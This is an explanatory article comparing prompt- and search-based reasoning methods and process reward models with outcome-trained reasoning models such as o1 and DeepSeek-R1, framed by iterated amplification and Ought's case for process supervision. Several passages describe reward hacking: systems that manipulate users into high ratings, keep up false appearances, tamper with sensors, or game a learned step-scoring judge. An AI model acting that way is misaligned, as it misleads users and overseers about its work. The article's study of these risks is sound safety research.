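# Hand-structured reasoning methods, outcome-trained reasoning models, and what the change says about training by decomposition

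## What hand-structured reasoning is and why it was proposed as a way to train AI

Hand-structured reasoning is reasoning by a language model in which people design how the problem is split into steps, how solutions are searched for, or how each step is scored. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers used it to improve models' answers, with prompts that split a problem into parts, programs that searched over partial solutions, and scoring models that marked each step. From September 2024, models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, first OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek's R1, overtook those methods on mathematics, programming and science questions. The change is relevant to an older idea in AI safety, that of training AI systems on answers people reach by splitting a hard task into easier ones.

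A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software around it picks one, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) so that the tokens that really came next get a higher probability. They can then train it the same way on text they choose, such as questions paired with good answers. This is supervised learning, and somebody or something has to supply the good answers.

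Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer the model produces. A marking procedure assigns this score, called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Marking takes little effort on a checkable task, where a program can compare the final answer with a known result or run the submitted code against tests. An outcome reward is based only on this final mark.

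Chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. A model that must answer at once has only a fixed amount of computation to do so. Writing out its working gives it more computation and lets it build on earlier steps. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering.

### Four places where people can fix the structure

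A small problem shows where human design can enter. A school has 12 classes of 25 pupils, 40 per cent of the pupils come by bus, and a bus holds 30. How many buses does the school need? (Four.)

1. The prompt or program at use. A person writes instructions, or a fixed program of several model calls, that asks first for the number of pupils, then for the number who ride the bus, then for the division. The model's weights stay as they were.
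2. The search procedure. A program asks the model for several possible next lines, scores them, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. People decide what counts as a line, how many lines to keep and when to go back.
3. The reward for each step. During training, people mark "12 × 25 = 300" and every later line separately, or a model trained on such marks does it for them. This is process supervision, and the marking model is a process reward model.
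4. The training target. A person splits the question, collects answers to the parts and combines them, and developers train the model to give the combined answer directly. The split shapes which answer the model learns to give. It does not dictate how the model gets there.

Step rewards and outcome rewards can score the same solution differently, even on a problem this easy. A solution that miscalculates 12 × 25 as 290 then gets 116 bus riders and 3.87 buses, which rounds up to the correct answer of four. An outcome reward gives that solution full credit, but a reward for each step would catch the trace error, meaning a wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right.

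Designers often combine these kinds of structure, and arguments about "decomposition" easily shift from one kind to another, but the evidence covers some kinds better than others. Researchers have directly compared prompts, search procedures and step rewards with outcome-trained models. Those comparisons don't include large models trained on targets that people built by decomposition, so any conclusions drawn from them about the training target are inferences.

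### Iterated amplification

The proposal to put human structure into the training target is older than the prompting methods. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) began *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* by asking where a training signal comes from. An algorithm can supply it for some tasks, such as by determining who won a game of Go, and a person can supply it for others by labelling an image or judging whether a car drives well. But nobody can reliably perform or judge tasks such as designing a transit system, making economic policy or defending a large computer network. The results of a transit system design take around ten years to appear, which is far too slow to learn from.

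Developers who lack a signal for such a task usually use something they can measure instead. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of user satisfaction, which correlates with long-term benefit to society until a system optimises hard for it. The system may then keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. A better signal for tasks that people cannot judge would therefore let AI learn more tasks and make it safer.

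Their scheme, iterated amplification, builds the training signal from a person's ability to divide a task. Here is one pass on a transit question that they sketch in an appendix.

1. The question is which of two designs for a city's public transport is better.
2. The person poses three sub-questions. Which design is more useful? Which costs less in total? What risks or problems does each one have? A separate copy of the current model answers each of them.
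3. The person reads the three answers and combines them into a verdict, for instance that the first design is better because its extra cost buys service for districts that now have none. This takes value judgements about how much a benefit is worth and which risks are acceptable.
4. Developers train the model on the pair of question and verdict, so that it learns to give that verdict when it sees the question alone.

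If the model is X, the person is H, the question is Q and the sub-questions are Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, the verdict is A = H(Q, X(Q₁), X(Q₂), X(Q₃)), and training pushes X(Q) towards A. On the next pass, the copies of the model that answer the sub-questions are slightly better, so the person's combined answers are slightly better too, and the model again learns to match them. The sub-questions are also treated as questions and split in turn. Usefulness, for example, splits into whose needs each design serves, how many passengers it can carry and how often it will break down.

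At first the model's answers are useless, so the person works alone and can answer only the simplest questions. The model learns those answers, the person uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and the range of questions they can answer grows. If every question splits into three, a tree ten levels deep has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions at the bottom, far more than anyone could work through by hand for each new problem. When training succeeds, the model approximates in one step the answer the whole tree would have produced. Because people are slow, a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses sub-questions and combines answers, and it generates the training pairs.

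In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, Christiano and Amodei wrote that people must be able to identify the smaller parts of a given piece of a task and do the smallest parts themselves. For example, defending a network can be divided into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest parts might be telling whether a single line of a log file looks suspicious.

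The split only has to work well enough that ten copies working together do a little better than one copy alone, because the combined answer is then worth learning from. Christiano and colleagues expected the finished model to drop the split and reach answers in its own way, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole, because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately is often inefficient. The scheme therefore differs from a designed program that runs every time someone uses the model.

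Iterated amplification most closely resembles the method behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a search procedure finds better moves than the network would choose alone, the network learns to match them, and the cycle repeats. Iterated amplification, however, has no external standard like who wins the game, and what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the parts. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name imitative amplification for the version in which the model copies the combined answer. Christiano and colleagues also foresaw a version in which the combined judgement becomes a reward and the model learns by reinforcement. They tested only the copying version, on five toy problems, with a hard-coded algorithm in place of the person.

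### Ought's case for supervising process

Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit, turned this into a general position in a 2022 post by Stuhlmüller and Byun. They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based, where people understand how the task divides and supervise the reasoning steps directly, to outcome-based, where developers optimise the whole system at once and supervise only the final result. For answering questions, the outcome-based design is one network trained to go from question to answer. The process-based design uses separate networks, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback, to turn the question into web searches, pull relevant extracts from the results, and shorten a long answer. "Process" here covers the designed program that these networks make up as well as step rewards.

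People already trust a lot of work because of the process used to produce it. Stuhlmüller and Byun gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier copy to observe, but they expected the telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and modules.

They gave two reasons for building AI in the same way. The first is that outcome data for many of the most valuable tasks is expensive or impossible to collect. Nobody can train on the thirty-year consequences of a policy, while data on what keeps people watching videos arrives within minutes. If developers only know how to train on outcomes, AI will get good at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuasion, sooner than at forecasting, governance or AI safety research. The second is that outcome measures can be gamed. They do not fully separate what is good from what seems good, and a capable enough optimiser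 will tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easier way to a high score. A system built from parts with understood roles, each judged on how well it fills its role, is harder to game in this way.

Stuhlmüller and Byun then asked which kind of system would prevail, and described both as attractors, designs that are hard to leave once entrenched. A system is pulled towards outcomes when a developer starts with a sensible division of the task, then adjusts all the parts together to raise one overall metric. The metric improves, but the parts gradually lose their separate meanings. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that, if only one metric counts, training the whole system end to end will nearly always beat keeping the parts separate.

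The pull towards process, in their account, depends on the system's parts checking each other. When one part proposes a change that would improve results but blur the roles, another part evaluates the proposal and rejects it. They admitted that this attractor looked much narrower than the other. A commenter on the post doubted that it was an attractor at all, since the people maintaining such a system would be under strong pressure to optimise for the overall metric and had no evident reason to add a rule against doing so. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to succeed through reuse, because a generic vision network that serves many robots, for example, spreads its training cost over all of them.

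They left open whether process-based or outcome-based systems would prevail. In 2022 they thought process-based systems were ahead, because most software used little machine learning and used it for small, interpretable steps. But they noted that end-to-end systems had replaced structured ones in vision and language, and they did not know how to make structured systems competitive on standard benchmarks. They also thought DeepMind and OpenAI were better equipped for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process. They expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would see that supervising process was better and would probably switch to it for the highest-stakes uses, provided someone had worked out how by then.

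So worse results on benchmarks with known answers do not refute Ought's case for process-based systems, since Ought had allowed for them in advance. They do make the case harder to act on, because a wide performance gap adds to the pressure to optimise end to end. Stuhlmüller and Byun had expected that pressure to weaken as process-based systems improved.

### The bitter lesson

The term "the bitter lesson", used for the history of structured systems losing, comes from a short essay by a reinforcement-learning researcher. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The chess program that defeated Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go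 followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features such as edge detectors. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helped at first in each case and satisfied the researcher, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning.

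Others have applied the argument to reasoning. A prompt that splits a problem, a rule for backing up in a search and a score for each step all encode someone's idea of how to solve problems, and Sutton warned against "building in how we think we think". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts from a similar hypothesis, that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". Hoogland, in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, took R1 to show that the simplest approach, "guess & check", might be enough without step-scoring models or tree search. Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI makes a milder argument, which Martin (2025) quotes as a rule for engineers. Chung says they should add the structure that current computation and data require, then remove it later because it will limit further improvement. On this view, hand-structured reasoning was a reasonable temporary measure in 2022.

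How much of this follows from Sutton's essay is disputable. Search is one of the two methods he favours, so his essay partly supports a program that explores thousands of partial solutions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the convolutional networks behind the success in vision contain a good deal of human design, since people built their front end to recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame. Sutton had allowed for convolution, but the objection shows that the amount of human-designed structure does not determine whether a method goes against the essay. According to the AI-safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, the essay's lesson is a warning against encoding knowledge of a particular domain, not against general-purpose engineering.

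Iterated amplification is hard to place on either side of that boundary. A person supplied domain knowledge by choosing the three sub-questions about transit. But the scheme differs from a program that scripts every step in three ways. It uses extra computation to run more copies and build deeper trees, Christiano and colleagues expected a sophisticated model to eventually choose the sub-questions itself, and the trained model keeps none of the human structure.

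Sutton's examples all have an external measure of success, a condition his essay does not discuss. A chess or Go program wins or loses, a transcript matches the spoken words or doesn't, and an image has a label, so search and learning had a target. Christiano and colleagues had stated this condition a year earlier. They wrote that with an external measure of quality, an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best, and no person would need to propose a decomposition. They intended their method for tasks that have no such measure.

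## Prompts and search procedures that split a problem into parts

In 2022 and 2023, researchers published four well-known methods that add structure through a prompt or a program that calls the model, without retraining it. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model worked solutions, and self-consistency takes a majority vote across many solutions to the same problem. Least-to-most prompting asks the model for a list of sub-questions and then for their answers. Tree of thoughts searches over partial solutions.

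### Chain-of-thought prompting

Few-shot prompting shows a language model how to do a task by putting a few solved examples before the new question. Ordinarily, each example is a question followed by its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a written solution between the two. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution is that the cans hold 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. In the new question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included written solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

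Chain-of-thought prompting uses a single call to the model. The model receives worked examples and a new question, then writes a chain of thought followed by an answer. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic tests. Of the four methods, this one imposes the least human structure, because nobody tells the model how to divide the new problem.

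Only very large models benefited. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that typically take two to eight steps, the prompts more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. Models with far fewer than about 100 billion weights wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and scored no better than before, or worse. On single-step problems, the prompts made little difference or lowered scores, even for large models.

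Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out the steps helps. To check whether the model benefited just from having more tokens to compute with, they had it write a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. It scored about the same as when it answered immediately. It also gained nothing from writing the reasoning after the answer. So the model was using the content of the steps, at least on these problems. The researchers also read the reasoning behind 50 correct answers by Google's LaMDA model and found errors in two.

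The wording of the examples still mattered. One test asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people either flip it or leave it alone. Accuracy was 99.6 per cent with examples written by one author of the paper and 71.4 per cent with examples written by another. Two co-authors could not write a working prompt for reversing a list of five items, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

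### Self-consistency

Wei and colleagues had the model choose the most probable token at each step, which produces one chain per question. An early error in that chain usually makes the answer wrong. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) kept the prompt but changed how the answer is produced from it.

1. The program sends the same prompt to the model 40 times. The software now picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the chains differ.
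2. The program reads the final answer from each chain and ignores the working.
3. It returns the answer that occurs most often.

If the answers are a₁ to aₘ, the output is the most common answer, the value a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is one for a match and zero otherwise. If five chains for the school-bus problem end in 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4, the program returns 4. The method relies on right chains agreeing while wrong chains make different errors.

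On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's score from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. A much smaller model with 20 billion parameters went from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains that the model assigned a higher probability. This weighted vote scored 74.1 per cent, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned nearly the same probability to every chain. They took this as a sign that the model could not distinguish well between its correct and incorrect solutions. This weakness matters much more when a search depends on the model's judgement.

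Voting works only when answers can match exactly, as numbers or multiple-choice letters can. Two policy memos never match exactly, though Wang and colleagues thought a good measure of agreement between texts might extend the method to them. Voting also fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. But it is easy to design, and later pipelines such as Medprompt, for medical examination questions, used it as one component.

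### Least-to-most prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting did badly on problems harder than the examples in the prompt. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, responded by making splitting a problem and solving its parts separate steps. In one of their problems, Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the task is to find how many they have together. The full method takes three calls to the model for this problem.

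1. The first call contains examples of problems split into sub-questions, followed by the new problem. The model returns the sub-question "How many apples does Anna have?", and the original question goes at the end of the list.
2. The second call contains examples of solved sub-questions, then the problem and the first sub-question. The model answers that Anna has 2 + 5 = 7 apples.
3. The third call includes that answer and asks the original question. The model answers that 5 + 7 = 12.

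In least-to-most prompting, a model M answers the sub-questions q₁, q₂, … of a problem x in order, and its i-th answer is aᵢ = M(x, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, qᵢ). One pass of iterated amplification is similar, but in least-to-most prompting the model also does the person's part, and there is no training.

Its best-known result comes from SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands into actions. "Look thrice after jump", for example, means one jump and then three looks. In the hardest version, the length split, the test commands need longer action sequences than the training examples. Zhou and colleagues wrote 8 examples that show how to split a command. One of them splits "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". Another 14 examples show how to translate short commands into actions. With these prompts, OpenAI's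 code-davinci-002 got 99.7 per cent of the test right, against 16.2 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting. Both methods used the same 14 translation examples, so the gap comes from the splitting. Specialised systems had needed more than 15,000 training examples to reach such scores.

SCAN, however, suits the method unusually well. Its commands follow a small grammar, the wording of each command shows how to split it, and Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every kind of command. They got a similar result, 74.0 per cent against 31.8, when they asked the model to string together the last letters of twelve words, a task where the split is just as mechanical.

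The advantage nearly disappeared on GSM8K, where the main difficulty is finding the split. Least-to-most prompting scored 62.4 per cent and chain-of-thought prompting 60.9. Least-to-most prompting did better on problems with at least five steps (45.2 against 39.1 per cent) and slightly worse on those with two (74.5 against 76.7). Zhou and colleagues tested a simplified version, with one worked example and with splitting and solving in a single call, and they thought separate prompts might do better. Wang and colleagues had already raised the same model's score on GSM8K from 60.1 to 78.0 per cent by voting among the answers from sampled chains. They used more examples and 40 chains per question, so the comparison is loose, but sampling more chains seems to have helped far more on ordinary word problems than prompting for an explicit split.

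### Tree of thoughts

In a chain of thought, the model builds on each line it has written, and on some problems the first line determines whether it succeeds. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that about 60 per cent of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first equation. Their four-part program lets the model generate several first equations and discard the bad ones.

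- A *state* is the problem together with the steps so far, s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]. The designer decides what a step is. In the Game of 24 it is one equation, in a crossword it is one word, and in a writing task it is a plan for the whole passage.
- A *proposal* is a call that shows the model a state and asks for possible next steps.
- An *evaluation* is a call that shows the model a state and asks how promising it is. For the Game of 24, the model tries a few combinations of the remaining numbers and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program asks three times and turns the replies into a score.
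- *Breadth-first search* extends every surviving state with its proposed steps, scores all the new states, keeps the best b of them and repeats. Yao and colleagues used b = 5 and three rounds, one for each equation.

Here is how the search can run on the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13.

1. The model proposes several first equations. Among them are 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
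2. The model evaluates each state. From 6, 9 and 13 it can quickly see a way to 24. From 10, 13 and 13 it can try 13 + 13 − 10 = 16 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, and in fact no combination gives 24. If the model correctly answers "impossible", this state scores badly, drops out of the best five, and the program never extends it.
3. In the second round, the model extends 6, 9 and 13 with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6.
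4. In the third round it finds 6 × 4 = 24, and a last call writes out the solution as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4.0 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting and 74 per cent with tree of thoughts, or 45 per cent when tree of thoughts kept only one state per round. Comparing 4 with 74 per cent overstates the benefit of searching, because the first figure comes from a single chain, while tree of thoughts generates about 5,500 tokens per game. A hundred separate chains take about 6,700 tokens. A majority vote over a hundred chains solved 9.0 per cent of games, and in 49 per cent of games at least one of the hundred chains was right. The 49 per cent is the fairest comparison, since a few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 24 and pick out the right chain. Tree of thoughts beat it by 25 points with fewer generated tokens, although at OpenAI's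 prices it cost $0.74 per game, compared with $0.47 for the hundred chains.

Yao and colleagues tested two more tasks, one of which was small crosswords. For these they used depth-first search, which fills in the most promising word, continues until some remaining clue looks impossible, and then goes back to try another word. It got 60 per cent of words right, against 15.6 per cent for chain-of-thought prompting, and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. When the search could not go back, it got 20 per cent of words right.

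The other task was to write a passage of four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. It has no correct answer, so the model drafted five plans, voted for the best one, and then did the same with five full passages. In a blind comparison, some of the paper's authors preferred the tree's passage in 41 of 100 cases and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the rest about equal. This is modest evidence that search can help on tasks without a correct answer. However, a much simpler procedure, in which the model wrote a passage directly and then revised it a few times, did as well when GPT-4 graded the results. Those passages averaged 7.67 out of 10, and the tree's averaged 7.56.

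### Bad splits and lost branches

Least-to-most prompting writes its list of sub-questions in the first call, and no later call revises it. Suppose the list for the school-bus problem leaves out the question of how many pupils take the bus. The later calls then compute 12 × 25 = 300 and 300 ÷ 30 = 10, and the program returns the wrong answer, ten buses, even though every calculation is correct.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had missed once a person split the problem well. They were not surprised, because someone who knows how to divide a problem into parts they can solve has more or less solved it. The result is evidence that the difficulty lies in choosing the sub-questions, which is the skill that iterated amplification requires of a person. It is weaker evidence that the model could manage the rest alone, since a good split can contain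 much of the solution.

A model can divide a problem well and still combine the parts incorrectly. With least-to-most prompting, the model made 13 errors on the SCAN length split. In seven of them it treated "after" as "and", which can produce the right actions in the wrong order.

Tree of thoughts can recover from a bad step, but only within limits that the designer sets. Breadth-first search never returns to a state that has dropped out of the best five, so one unduly low rating in the first round can remove the only route to a solution. Depth-first search can go back to earlier states, but neither search can change what the designer counted as a step, so neither will find a solution that needs a different kind of step.

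### Cost and design for each task

Yao and colleagues chose tasks on which GPT-4 struggled and search was useful. In February 2025, Parashar, Olson and colleagues published a broader comparison, Sys2Bench, in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*. It covers eleven tasks in arithmetic, logic, common sense, puzzles and planning. They tested chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency with five chains, tree of thoughts, and RAP, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to run trial continuations and makes more model calls on branches whose trials have scored well. No method did best on every task.

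For one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, they also counted the tokens each method generated over a whole task. In Blocksworld, one of the three tasks counted, the model must give a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.

| Method | Blocksworld | Game of 24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 3.5% (32,000 tokens) | 6.0% (8,000) | 79.8% (19,000) |
| Self-consistency | 4.5% (170,000) | 6.0% (40,000) | 86.7% (240,000) |
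| Tree of thoughts | 13.9% (1.1 million) | 1.0% (36 million) | 60.0% (4.4 million) |
| RAP | 46.8% (490,000) | 1.0% (15 million) | 87.3% (9.9 million) |

On the Game of 24, tree of thoughts used 4,500 times as many tokens as a single chain and solved fewer games. On GSM8K, it lowered the model's score by almost 20 points. RAP did very well on Blocksworld, where the model can predict how each move changes the stacks, but on GSM8K it used about 40 times as many tokens as self-consistency and scored less than one point higher.

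Larger models benefited more from tree search on the Game of 24. Tree of thoughts solved 69 per cent of games with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 62 per cent with GPT-4o, which cost around $60 per hundred games. The advantage did not extend to planning, where the large Llama model solved 52.1 per cent of Blocksworld problems with self-consistency and 19.9 per cent with tree of thoughts. The tree's benefit on Blocksworld and on planning trips between cities faded once solutions needed more than about four steps, and then it did worse than a single chain. Parashar and colleagues suggested that small biases in each choice add up along a branch. They also tested OpenAI's o1 with a plain request and no examples, and it solved 99.2 per cent of Blocksworld problems and 73 per cent of the Game of 24. Because o1 is a different model, these scores do not isolate the effect of dropping the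 search program.

Some of the poor results for tree of thoughts may come from how Parashar and colleagues implemented it. Their program prompted the model to rate states from 1 to 10, and for the smallest model it used token probabilities instead of written ratings. The original program for the Game of 24 used neither. Someone has to make choices like these again for every task, which adds to the work of using the method.

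The other methods also need task-specific prompts, to varying degrees. Zhou and colleagues found that examples of splitting a maths problem did not teach the model to split a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which needs its own prompt. Parashar and colleagues tested RAP on only eight of their eleven tasks, because recasting each task as a planning problem took extensive work on the prompts. Yao and colleagues wrote one general-purpose version of tree of thoughts, in which the model votes on five strategies and then on five solutions. It raised GPT-4's score on 100 GSM8K questions from 86 to 90 per cent, but this gain is small given that tree of thoughts can use five to a hundred times as many tokens as a single chain.

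### Judging partial solutions

A search helps only if the evaluations keep good states and drop bad ones, and GPT-4 did this unreliably on the crosswords. It sometimes rated a clue "impossible" in a puzzle that the search had solved. In one case, it mistook the correct answer "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a spelling mistake. When Yao and colleagues stopped the program from dropping any states, it reached complete solutions to four puzzles, three of which it had missed before. But it did worse overall, with the share of correct words falling from 60 to 41.5 per cent, because it used its limited steps on hopeless branches.

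They also mixed two models on the Game of 24 to see whether proposing steps or evaluating them was harder. The program solved 74 per cent of games with GPT-4 in both roles and 19 per cent with the weaker GPT-3.5 in both. Using GPT-4 only for proposals and GPT-3.5 for evaluations gave 64 per cent, while swapping the roles gave 31 per cent, so better proposals helped more than better evaluations.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, repeated this kind of test with open models of several sizes. When a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights made the proposals, tree of thoughts solved at most 1.9 per cent of games, while the same model solved 2.3 per cent by answering directly. A 70-billion-weight model solved 10.4 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting. When that model made the proposals for tree of thoughts, the method solved 10.8 per cent with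 a 2-billion-weight evaluator, 33.4 per cent with an 8-billion one and 33.8 per cent with a 70-billion one. The researchers concluded that the quality of the proposals matters more than the quality of the evaluations, and recommended pairing a large proposer with a small evaluator.

Their figures support the recommendation, but they also show that evaluation matters. Moving from the smallest evaluator to the middle one tripled the number of games solved. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues replaced the evaluating model with an artificial one whose accuracy they could set, and the success rate rose with accuracy. Better evaluation would therefore have helped a great deal, but the largest model judged little better than one about a ninth of its size. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work with a single proposing model, in which tree search needed an evaluator that was right at least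 90 per cent of the time to beat the simpler method of ranking finished answers, and most models were less accurate than that.

Parashar and colleagues attribute the drop on GSM8K to the same weakness. They think the model picks wrong intermediate steps because it is bad at checking its own work, though they did not measure its evaluations separately. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of later methods, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that tree search works best where a program can verify the final answer or where the scores for partial solutions are accurate. Programs can often verify final answers in mathematics and programming. To get accurate scores for partial solutions, developers can train a separate scoring model instead of prompting a general one.

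## Reward models that score each step

A reward model is a language model that developers train to score solutions rather than write them. The two main kinds are outcome reward models (ORMs), trained on solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was right, and process reward models (PRMs), trained on solutions with a label for each step.

An ORM therefore learns that the flawed school-bus solution is good, because it still ends in four buses despite calculating 12 × 25 as 290. A person labelling the same solution for a PRM marks the first line as wrong. In one labelling scheme, a step counts as correct only if all the steps before it are correct too, so every line gets a zero. In another, labelling stops at the first mistake.

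*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both models formally. For a question q and a solution x, the ORM computes p = ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer is right. The PRM computes pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ), the probability that step t is correct, given the question and the earlier steps. Training adjusts each model's weights to reduce the same kind of loss, −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], where y is the label (one or zero) and r is the score. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the label is one and 2.30 if it is zero, so the loss is largest when the model is confidently wrong. A PRM's loss is the sum over all the steps.

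An ORM can also score an unfinished solution after each step. The score then predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer, not whether the steps so far are valid. A search program choosing which partial solution to extend may need that prediction more than a judgment of validity. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) makes this point, noting that ordinary reward models may overlook where an incomplete solution will lead. According to *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), developers do not necessarily need step-level data to train a PRM, despite the model's name, and the most common automatic method uses only final answers.

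### Choosing among solutions and rewarding the model

The simpler use of a reward model is to choose among finished solutions. In best-of-N selection, a program samples N solutions to a problem, scores them with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. An ORM gives one score per solution, but a PRM scores each step, so the designer has to decide how to combine the scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct.

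Suppose the five steps of one solution score 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.90, for a product of about 0.30. A second solution has five steps that each score 0.90, for a product of about 0.59, so the program returns the second solution. The first solution loses because of its one doubtful step, even though its other four steps score at least as high as any in the second.

Some designers use the lowest step score instead of the product. Here the lowest scores are 0.40 and 0.90, so the choice is the same. The two rules can disagree on long solutions, because the product falls with every step. Twelve steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.54, which is lower than the 0.59 for five steps at 0.90, but their lowest score is higher.

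Reward models can also weight the majority vote used in self-consistency. The program adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. If two solutions with the answer 4 score 0.59 and 0.30, and one with the answer 5 scores 0.70, best-of-N selection returns 5, but the weighted vote returns 4, whose scores total 0.89.

The other use is in training, where the scores determine which solutions the generating model learns to write. An ORM gives one reward for a whole solution, while a PRM can give one after every step, which indicates where the solution went wrong.

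Training is also a harder test of the reward model than selection. When a reward model is used only for selection, a scoring mistake affects one answer and leaves the generating model unchanged. In training, the generating model learns to produce whatever scores well, including any steps the reward model overrates. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a PRM is a learned judge that can be gamed, a weakness developers avoid by using a program to check final answers. Good results in selection are therefore only weak evidence that a PRM will work as a training reward.

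### DeepMind's comparison on school word problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a language model with 70 billion weights and the GSM8K word problems. They defined process supervision broadly enough to include training a model to copy GSM8K's human-written solutions, since this gives the model feedback on every step.

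Their most outcome-based model started from a prompt with five worked examples and saw no other human-written solutions. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, learned from those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. People had to supply only the final answer to each problem, which is one to four tokens long, whereas a full solution takes hundreds.

To create training data for the PRM, annotators compared the model's solutions with GSM8K's own and marked the first major mistake in each. A major mistake was a step that contained an incorrect statement, or one that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers discarded about 20 per cent of the data because annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous, which left 1,560 annotated solutions with 9,856 labelled steps. Because this was so little data, they started the PRM from the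 ORM's weights, so the two reward models were not independent.

They also used both reward models in training. In the ORM version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from the one with the highest score. In the PRM version, it wrote 96 candidates for the first step, kept the best one, and repeated this for each later step until it reached an answer or 15 steps. It then learned from the steps it had kept.

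Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of all problems that a system answers incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correct answers whose working contains at least one wrong step. To estimate trace error, raters read 200 solutions with correct answers from each system. The lower figure in each of the table's ranges counts a solution as faulty only if both raters found an error, and the higher figure counts it if either did.

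| What the model learned from | How the program chose the answer | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Own solutions with right answers | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
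| Human-written solutions | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Human-written, then own with right answers | ORM | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Own solutions the ORM scored highest | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human-written, then own the ORM scored highest | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Human-written, then own steps the PRM scored highest | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

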